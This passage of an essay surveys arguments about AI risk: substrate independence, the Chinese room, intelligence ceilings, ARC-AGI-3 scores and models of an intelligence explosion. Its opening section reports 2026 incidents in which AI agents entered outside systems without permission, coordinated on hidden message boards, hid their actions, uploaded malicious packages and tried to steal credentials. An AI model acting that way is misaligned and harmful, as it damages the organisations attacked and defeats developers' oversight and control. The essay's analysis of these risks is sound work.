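Some relevant evidence arrived in the summer of 2026, when AI agents entered real computer systems without permission. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes what companies and researchers had reported by September:

| Company that built the agents | Reported intrusions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face (an AI company), a German wiki and RubyGems (a store of shared software); security researchers allege more than two dozen others |
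| Anthropic | Four outside companies |
| Meta | One outside company |

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents, which set up message boards without permission and used them to plan the break-in and hide what they had done. An independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI described its agents' actions in another intrusion, at RubyGems, as "benign", but the researchers who uncovered it said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords and other credentials.

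These incidents count as present harms by the critics' own standards, because they happened to identifiable organisations, investigators could study the records, and known companies had built and run the agents. They also resemble what safety researchers had long predicted, because the agents pursued a goal by means their developers had not intended, worked together and concealed their actions. Even a regulator who dealt only with present harms would now have to address AI systems escaping their developers' control.

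People disagree about how much the incidents reveal about the future. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the independent report, wrote that the Hugging Face case felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that later groups of agents would be better at hiding what they had done. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* treats the agents as powerful tools and finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. It argues that new risks and their remedies usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

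Cotra's percentage is an impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring how close AI is to a takeover. An agent that breaks into a website is also still far from one that can defeat every attempt to shut it down. But whether an agent has desires or only follows patterns from its training matters less than it might seem. A company whose servers are under attack has the same problem in both cases, and the agent's developers still need to limit what it can reach and monitor what it does.

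### Whether present size should decide

Defenders of the long-run argument reply that the present size of a problem is a poor guide to its priority. If 100 people have a new disease and the number doubles every three days, more than 100,000 will have it within a month. A health ministry that ranked diseases by current cases would put this one near the bottom when it was easiest to stop.

A problem may also deserve attention because it could be disastrous, even if it probably won't be. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold weather on its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers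 thought the real risk was about 1 in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard for AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is about one in ten million per flight. He treats that as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. Surveys of AI researchers give a median estimate of 5% for the risk from AI, which is 500,000 times higher. He therefore thinks people who dismiss the danger, including *Nature*'s editors, need to be extraordinarily sure they are right.

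Price's principle is a strong answer to anyone who wants to ignore existential risk altogether. It is less useful for dividing a budget, because it shows that a risk deserves attention but not how much. Price also relies on experts to decide which remote dangers are worth considering, and Bender complains that journalists and politicians choose the wrong experts. Price himself says that governing AI well requires dealing with both present harms and existential risk.

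Critics answer that priorities should be urgent as well as important. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had probably begun. It argued that if the executives believed existing AI or its immediate successors could kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed them over to governments.

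This is a good test of whether the executives believed the danger was immediate. It doesn't show that work on a later danger can wait, since a flood defence that takes ten years to build has to be started ten years before the flood. Waiting is safer if people will have many chances to intervene. Blake Richards and others have argued that they will, because even a superintelligent system would depend on humans for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these later chances would help much, since such a system might manipulate people or earn money to get what it needed. They have more confidence in decisions that people make before building such a system.

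Critics can also argue that work on present harms would reduce the distant danger anyway. If an AI catastrophe would need careless developers, reckless users or weak regulators, then holding companies responsible today should make it less likely. A government that can't make a company pay for a wrongful arrest seems unlikely to control one that is building superintelligence. Brauner and Chan, who take extinction seriously, agree in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with current problems could help to prevent it.

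Swoboda and colleagues accept much of this but reject the conclusion that catastrophic scenarios need little work of their own. Regulators may have to study those scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness are the most dangerous. Liability and independent inspection could help with both present harms and catastrophic risks, but other projects, such as testing whether a model will hide its goals or checking whether an algorithm underpays workers, help with only one.

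## Whether intelligence needs a living brain

Some critics reject premise 1, that machines can match human intelligence, because they think intelligence depends on living tissue, a body or something else that computers lack. Fisher and Severini list whether intelligence is possible without biology as one of three non-technical questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who don't. Experiments can still settle part of this question, because anyone can check what a machine can do.

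### What a machine can do and what it can feel

People often confuse whether a machine can do what intelligent beings do, such as prove a theorem or plan a journey, with whether it understands or feels anything while doing so.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The messages are typed so that the game doesn't penalise a machine for its appearance or a man for his physical limits.

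Turing admitted that his game might be unfair to machines, which could think in a way very unlike ours and so fail to pass for human. Failing the game therefore proves little, but he thought this objection would not matter if a machine could play the game well. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes 30 seconds over an addition and gets it wrong by 100, as a person might. Later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he accepted that consciousness is mysterious but doubted that the mystery must be solved before his question can be answered.

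The argument from AI's long-run scale depends only on what AI systems can do. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) measures intelligence by behaviour because systems that produced apparently superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. A deadly virus designed by an AI system would make people just as ill even if the system understood nothing about biology.

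Some parts of the longtermist case do depend on whether machines can feel. The largest estimates of future lives count digital minds, and Gloor's argument about suffering requires machines that can suffer. Someone who is sure that computers feel nothing can reject both and still accept the rest of the case.

### Why the material might not matter

Substrate independence is the claim that the same intelligent process can run on different physical materials. Turing supported it with the example of the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 19th century but never completed. Using wheels and cards, it could in principle have done the same calculations as an electronic computer, only more slowly. Turing concluded that electricity can't be what matters, even though computers and nervous systems both use it. He added that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate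 any machine that jumps between a finite number of definite states.

This argument depends on the premise that a brain is enough like such a machine. Turing noted that nothing is strictly a machine of this kind, because everything moves continuously. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A computer that rounds its numbers might therefore soon drift away from the brain it was imitating. It could not then reliably predict that person's exact thoughts, but it would be no less intelligent if its own thoughts were different and equally sensible.

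In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be one particular physical state of a human brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain too, and its nervous system is very different from a person's. He proposed that pain is whatever state plays the right role, such as following an injury and making the animal protect itself. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Putnam's argument depends on the premise that a mental state is nothing more than its role, which he later gave up. His examples were also all living animals, so they show that minds can exist in different kinds of brain, but not that they can exist in silicon. It is much easier to accept that an ability is nothing more than its role, because a good chess player is simply one who finds good moves.

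Chalmers gives a more direct argument, which has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate it, meaning simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. If they do, the result will be AI of at least human level.

He defends the claim that the brain is a machine by pointing out that every other organ appears to be one. Emulation should be possible because computers can simulate microscopic physical processes to any level of accuracy. Genewein and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call a widely accepted conjecture. The last premise is almost true by definition if we measure intelligence by behaviour.

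Emulation is the argument's weakest point in practice. An essay in The New Atlantis objects that nobody can emulate a brain without first knowing which of its physical properties a simulation can leave out. Simulating every molecule would avoid that choice but require a vast amount of computing power. The argument is therefore much better evidence that human-level AI is possible than that it is close. In 2010 Chalmers himself said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

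Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck or a history too complicated to repeat. Nobody knows how lucky our ancestors were, but the argument still shows that a blind physical process can produce intelligence.

### The Chinese room

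The philosopher John Searle rejected the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. In a 1980 paper he imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters. His answers convince the people outside that they are talking to a Chinese speaker, even though he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it also handles symbols by their form and has no access to what they mean.

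Searle thought that understanding comes from the brain's causal powers, meaning what its biology physically brings about. In his view, a simulated brain would no more produce understanding than a simulated rainstorm would make anyone wet. He allowed that a machine made of something other than neurons might understand Chinese if it had the same causal powers, but not merely by running a program.

Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. Chalmers thinks a system that copied the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would understand and be conscious too. Philosophers haven't settled this dispute.

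The argument from scale doesn't need machines to understand what they say, because Searle's example assumes that the room gives excellent answers. A proof written by a simulated mathematician is still a proof that other people can check and use, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible response to every possible conversation, and he denied that it would be intelligent. The same reply works against him, because the machine would by design respond sensibly.

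### Gödel, the body and complex systems

Other objections do claim that machines will be less able than people. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement that the rules can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this limit applies to every computer, because computers follow formal rules, but not to a human mathematician, who can see that the unprovable statement is true. He concluded that no computer can equal a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument and concluded that human understanding must depend on physical processes that no computer can simulate, probably quantum ones.

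The best reply is that the mathematician can see the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. She may know this about a simple system, but she couldn't check it for rules complicated enough to describe her own brain, and people contradict themselves often enough to make their consistency doubtful. Chalmers adds that even if Penrose is right about the physics, engineers might build machines that use the same quantum processes. Gödel's limit also hasn't stopped computers from doing mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention, among recent achievements of AI, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

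Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), criticised the AI of his time, which relied on explicit facts and rules. He argued that human skill depends on having a body, needs and a place in the world, which let people notice what matters without working through a list. For example, a waiter knows that a customer's raised hand matters and the colour of her coat doesn't. A programmer could write a rule for this, but the machine would need another rule for when to apply the first, and so on without end.

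This was a strong objection to rule-based AI, and the field's disappointments supported much of it. But Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works without symbolic rules, and Chalmers replies that people could build artificial systems of that kind. Today's leading models are neural networks, which learn from examples and have no hand-written list of what is relevant. The remaining objection is that these models need a body. This is most plausible for physical skills such as nursing or plumbing, and less plausible for designing software or planning an attack on a computer network.

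Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object on mathematical grounds in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that the human mind and brain form a complex system that constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings and changes how it behaves. In their view, no set of equations can model such a system well enough to predict it, and data about its past are not representative of its future behaviour. They conclude that computers can't reproduce human intelligence, because computers can run only mathematical models. Conversation is one of their main examples, because what counts as a sensible reply can change with every sentence.

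Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that nobody will ever predict a particular person's behaviour in detail. But a machine can match someone's abilities without predicting her behaviour, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without knowing what she will play. Evolution also produced the brain without using equations to describe it. And the fluency of language models since 2022 makes conversation a much weaker example of something machines can't do. Their point about data still suggests a useful test, which is how machines handle situations unlike anything in their training.

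### A proof that learning cannot get there

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation. But they argue that no one could build a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, and they offer a mathematical proof.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

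chance of a human-like response ≥ (number of human-like responses ÷ number of possible responses) + a small margin

If 10 of 1,000 possible responses would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and her program has to do a little better than that. She doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof compares her task with an abstract puzzle. A solver gets sample inputs with yes-or-no answers and is told that either some short, efficient program always gives the right answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must decide which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that this puzzle is intractable, meaning the work needed becomes astronomical as the inputs get longer.

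Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it to solve the puzzle as follows:

1. Give the method the puzzle's samples in place of data about people.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats guessing, conclude that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, conclude that none does.

Such a method would quickly solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it cannot exist. They say any AI built within the next few decades will therefore be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until somebody tests it carefully.

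In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in the first of these steps. A method that learns from data about people need not work on the puzzle's samples, because those can follow almost any pattern, while human behaviour is much more regular. People who play chess, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. The proof shows that no method can quickly learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that can't be learned.

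His counterexample is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", every step of the proof stays the same, so learning to label the photographs should also be intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same kind of substitution would also lead to the false conclusion that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

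Guerzhoy considers a way to repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms, such as those used in encryption, have outputs that no learner could predict from examples. But people do long calculations with pen and paper, and the task might be much easier for a machine that could see the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is also about machines that behave like people. The argument from scale is about machines that can do what people can do, and an AI scientist could make the discoveries even if it were very unlike a human one.

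### What digital systems have that brains lack

If machines can match human abilities, being digital would give them advantages that brains lack. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow with computing power.

| Advantage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Today's language models can take in several books within seconds |
| Faster thinking | Developers can speed up each step or run more steps at once |
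| Larger memory | Models already memorise large parts of the internet |
| Moving between machines | A system can switch to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running |
| Exact copying | A copy includes everything the original has learned, and its owners can pause it, store it or restore it |
| Shared learning | Identical copies can pool what each has learned directly, without having to explain it in words |

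Shared learning and exact copying are the AI abilities least like anything people can do. Exact copying would let developers run huge numbers of AI workers at once. Genewein and colleagues warn, however, that a system can't always learn what to do by replaying someone else's experience, because watching an action may not reveal what caused what.

Genewein and colleagues concede that digital computers have several disadvantages. Analogue computation, which uses continuous physical quantities instead of digits, could in principle be more energy-efficient, and the brain uses only about 20 watts. Digital systems also have to convert signals every time they sense or affect the physical world. They also discuss a problem raised by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People can take in and pass on very little information compared with how much they process internally, so they have to form deep,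 general ideas about the world and one another. A machine that can read everything may never need such ideas and so may never form them. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

### The evidence from unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small turn-based games that test whether a machine without a brain can cope with something new. The games are played on a coloured grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and then do it. The games leave out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. They are a fair test of part of Dreyfus's objection because nobody tells the machine what is relevant.

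Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a good human player needs ten moves to finish a level and the machine needs 100, the machine gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, for that level. At the launch in March, the best AI model scored 0.50%.

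By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's scores varied with how much reasoning the testers allowed it:

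| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI had already reported the effect of memory in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

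The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because it gives every company's model the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the human test, because people don't forget their train of thought after each move. The foundation's original paper opposed using harnesses for official scores, partly because hand-made ones often worked on one game and failed on another. One harness raised an Anthropic model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. This is evidence against software built around particular games, but much weaker evidence against a general-purpose memory.

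With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

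High scores can also come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier tests, because a Google model used their colour code without being told it. The new test games are private and differ from the public examples, which reduces the risk, but a company could still train its models on lookalikes. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The result is strong evidence that a machine can learn some unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do, but it is no evidence that Astra understands or enjoys the games.

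### What would count against substrate independence

A machine's failure at some task is weak evidence that the task needs biology, because the cause may be the software. Before September, someone could have cited ARC-AGI-3 scores as a sign that learning from scratch requires a brain.

Neuroscience could provide better evidence. If researchers found a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate, and showed that people lost their ability to reason when it stopped, Penrose would be right that digital computers can't match us. But intelligence would need living tissue only if every attempt to reproduce the process in other materials also failed.

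Emulating a small animal is a more practical test. If scientists simulated every known electrical and chemical process in a fly's brain and connected the simulation to a realistic body, but it still couldn't fly or feed, they would first look for something they had missed. If they added detail for decades without any improvement, while real flies with the same wiring behaved normally, the case for substrate independence would be much weaker.

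## Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level

Machines might be able to match human intelligence but never exceed it. Premise 2 (machines can exceed human intelligence) would then be false. AI could still add a great many workers, but none of them would think better than the best people.

An intelligence ceiling is a level of ability that a system cannot exceed. Some people claim that there is no ceiling at all, others that there is none at the human level, and others that there is one far above us. The first claim is almost certainly false, because a finite amount of matter and energy can do only a finite amount of computing in a given time. The other two are compatible, and the argument from long-run scale requires only that machines can pass the human level. A machine ten times as good at research as the best human team could change the world without being anywhere near infinitely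 intelligent.

### Google DeepMind's planning assumption

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. They assume that AI will not stop improving at a task just because it has caught up with the most capable human. They support this with three claims:

1. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643 on the Elo scale, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A gap that large gives the program an expected win rate of 98.8%. AI has also passed the best people at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins.
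2. AI systems are becoming more general. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Newer models can write programs, do mathematics and answer science questions, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks.
3. There is no known principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the best humans.

The chess result shows that the human level is not a ceiling for every task, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. A trend towards general systems could also end before those systems become superhuman. Shah and colleagues admit that their support for the third claim is "somewhat anecdotal", since it is mostly that they looked for a counterargument and found none. They add that several superhuman systems work very differently from people, which makes it less likely that human limits apply to them.

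This is enough for Shah and colleagues' purpose, because they are deciding what to prepare for. Planning for superhuman AI wastes some effort if a company never builds it, but a company that relies on human supervisors may be in serious trouble if its systems become too capable for them to check. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI to help supervise AI.

They also point out that automating human abilities and running them at a much larger scale and speed could achieve things that people never have. Somebody who believes that each mind has a ceiling could accept this, because a limit on what one AI system could think of wouldn't stop a million of them from getting more done.

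### A measure that does not refer to people

It is hard to say whether machines can pass the human level without saying what the level measures. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention people. An agent's intelligence is its average success across all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

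intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the task. The real sum has infinitely many terms, but suppose there were only two tasks, with shortest programs three and five digits long. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second would score (1/8 × 0.8) + (1/32 × 0.4) = 0.1125.

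Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. Genewein, Legg, Hutter and colleagues explain how it works. AIXI starts with every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer could simulate, and gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and chooses the action with the best expected long-run reward, which sometimes means exploring to learn more. No other agent can do better on the weighted average, though one may do better on a particular task.

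Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation. Programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power, but the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts for each small gain. The theory also treats AIXI as separate from the world it models, although researchers have begun to extend the theory to agents that are part of their world.

The theory defines a scale of intelligence with a maximum, and the human level has no special place on it. But the theory doesn't show how far below the maximum people are, because nobody can calculate a person's score. The measure also gives weight to a huge number of abstract tasks that no one cares about. The theory therefore supports the claim that "more intelligent than a human" is meaningful more strongly than it supports the prediction that someone will build a machine that fits the description.

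### Where the ceiling could be

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop AI from improving.

| Source of the ceiling | Why progress might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose an unfair game and could not predict some chaotic events |
| Available resources | The Solar System has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and spreading to others would be slow |
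| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may waste much of its computing power |
| Training data | Data may lack some kinds of knowledge, especially things people can't put into words |
| The first system | Flaws in the AI that starts the process may stall it before it reaches any other limit |

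Physics limits computing power, but the limit is far above the estimated power of a human brain. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if it used all the energy in its mass. The maximum number of operations per second is 2E ÷ πħ, where E is the energy and ħ is a constant of quantum physics, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is roughly 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Estimates for the brain vary widely, but a common one is 10¹⁵. Nobody could use Lloyd's computer, because it would behave like an exploding bomb. But even a machine that reached a billionth of a billionth of his limit would have vastly more computing power than a brain. Shah and colleagues cite Lloyd's estimate that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months beyond about 2250.

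Genewein and colleagues list other limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy. Experiments on living things, the weather or whole economies take time if nobody can simulate these systems accurately. Building things takes time and materials. Measurements are never perfectly precise. Some mathematical problems need impossible amounts of computing, and others can't be solved by any program. They conclude that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but that we can't tell from these limits whether it could, for example, cure ageing.

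All of these limits apply to people too, so they give no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. The exceptions are tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child.

A ceiling near the human level is more plausible if it comes from how developers train AI. Today's models learn mainly from things people have written. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", an idea from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, which would prevent such models from forming really new concepts. They imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reach general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or the tools of calculus.

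Nobody has run that experiment at full scale, and people needed more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein. In some areas machines have already moved beyond human examples. One version of DeepMind's Go program became superhuman by playing only against itself, though every game gave it a clear result to learn from. Ord points out that much recent progress also comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check, and that performance may level off where there is no such check. A developer can reward a model for a valid proof, but it's much less clear how to reward it for a work of history better than any historian has written.

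AI might therefore surpass people easily in mathematics and programming but struggle to do so in history or ethics. Genewein and colleagues think an overall plateau at or near the human level is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. Even if each system hit the abstraction barrier, developers could still run more systems and run them faster.

### Whether there is one scale to climb

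Some doubters think the question is confused. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds can't be ranked on a single scale with superintelligence above humans. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but neither is more intelligent than a person. Kelly also sees no reason to think that any of these dimensions is unlimited.

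The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument the same year in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He thinks intelligence always develops in a particular body, environment and culture. Much of what lets people solve hard problems is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would not achieve much. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Ord summarises this as ability per unit of input, with inputs including data, computing power and built-in knowledge. By this measure, a model that does well because it has seen millions of examples could be less intelligent than a child who learns from three.

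Premise 2 doesn't depend on measuring intelligence with a single number, though Kelly and Chollet are right that such a number leaves out a lot. If machines became better than people at research, engineering, strategy and persuasion, it would hardly matter that they were worse at something else. Culture doesn't keep AI near the human level either, since AI systems can also read people's books and use their tools. People may not keep their advantage in learning efficiency. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, from a foundation that Chollet co-founded, GPT-6 Astra has already finished most levels in fewer moves than the typical successful player, though at a much higher cost.

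In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also deny that intelligence is one scale. They think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but are much more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think it should be compared with people who are using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people.

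That comparison works as long as the people contribute something. They acknowledge that in chess, a human working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this mostly to speed and expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. Whether they are right is an empirical question, unlike the question of what the word "intelligence" should mean.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

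The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known reason for expecting machines to become far more intelligent than humans. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI.

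In 1959 Good guessed that a machine would probably not be very useful until it was close to an intelligence explosion, so there would be little warning. He seems to have been wrong, since AI systems have been useful for years and already help build their successors.

Economists and AI researchers often model the process with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's ability, t is time, and dA/dt is how fast that ability is growing. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly present ability speeds up further growth. If r is 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles its rate of growth, so growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, doubling its ability less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

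Suppose r is 2, and k and the starting ability are both 1. Dividing both sides by A² and adding up the changes from the start gives 1 − 1/A = t, so A = 1/(1 − t). The table compares this with two smaller values of r.

| Time | Ability if r = ½ | Ability if r = 1 | Ability if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
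| 0.999 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 1,000 |

When r is 2, ability grows without limit as t approaches 1, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks real ability would become infinite. A model like this could still be useful if it described part of the rise well, just as exponential growth can describe bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

### Thorstad's objections

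The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that no one has good reason to expect self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than Chalmers or Bostrom has given. He argues that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, that one slow step can hold up the rest of the process, that physics limits how far hardware can improve, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

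The usual example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Sustaining it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that training 18 times as many people takes years and costs a lot, but running 18 times as many AI researchers might not. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many at the same cost after about 15 months. The extra AI researchers would only help with thinking, and they would still have to wait for their experiments.

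The claim about modest gains depends partly on how people measure performance. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale while computing power has grown exponentially. But Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither measure is obviously the correct one, so anyone who says that progress is slowing down or speeding up has to justify their choice of scale.

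Thorstad's objections count heavily against a sudden jump to vastly superhuman ability. They weaken premise 2 less, because machines could surpass people without an intelligence explosion, through decades of ordinary progress, as chess programs did in chess.

### The time each round takes

Ord gives another reason to doubt the equation, and this reason applies even if Thorstad is wrong about diminishing returns. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Developers must design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

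If every round of improvement takes at least a month, at most 12 can happen in a year, and 12 finite improvements, however large, can't add up to an infinite one. For a singularity, the rounds must therefore get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. The size of each gain matters much less, since adding the same small amount each time would be enough if infinitely many rounds fitted into one year.

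Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings together take only four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Suppose instead that no round can take less than a month, because factories need that long to make new chips. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and after that speed doubles every month. There is no longer a singularity, but computers still get about 4,000 times faster every year.

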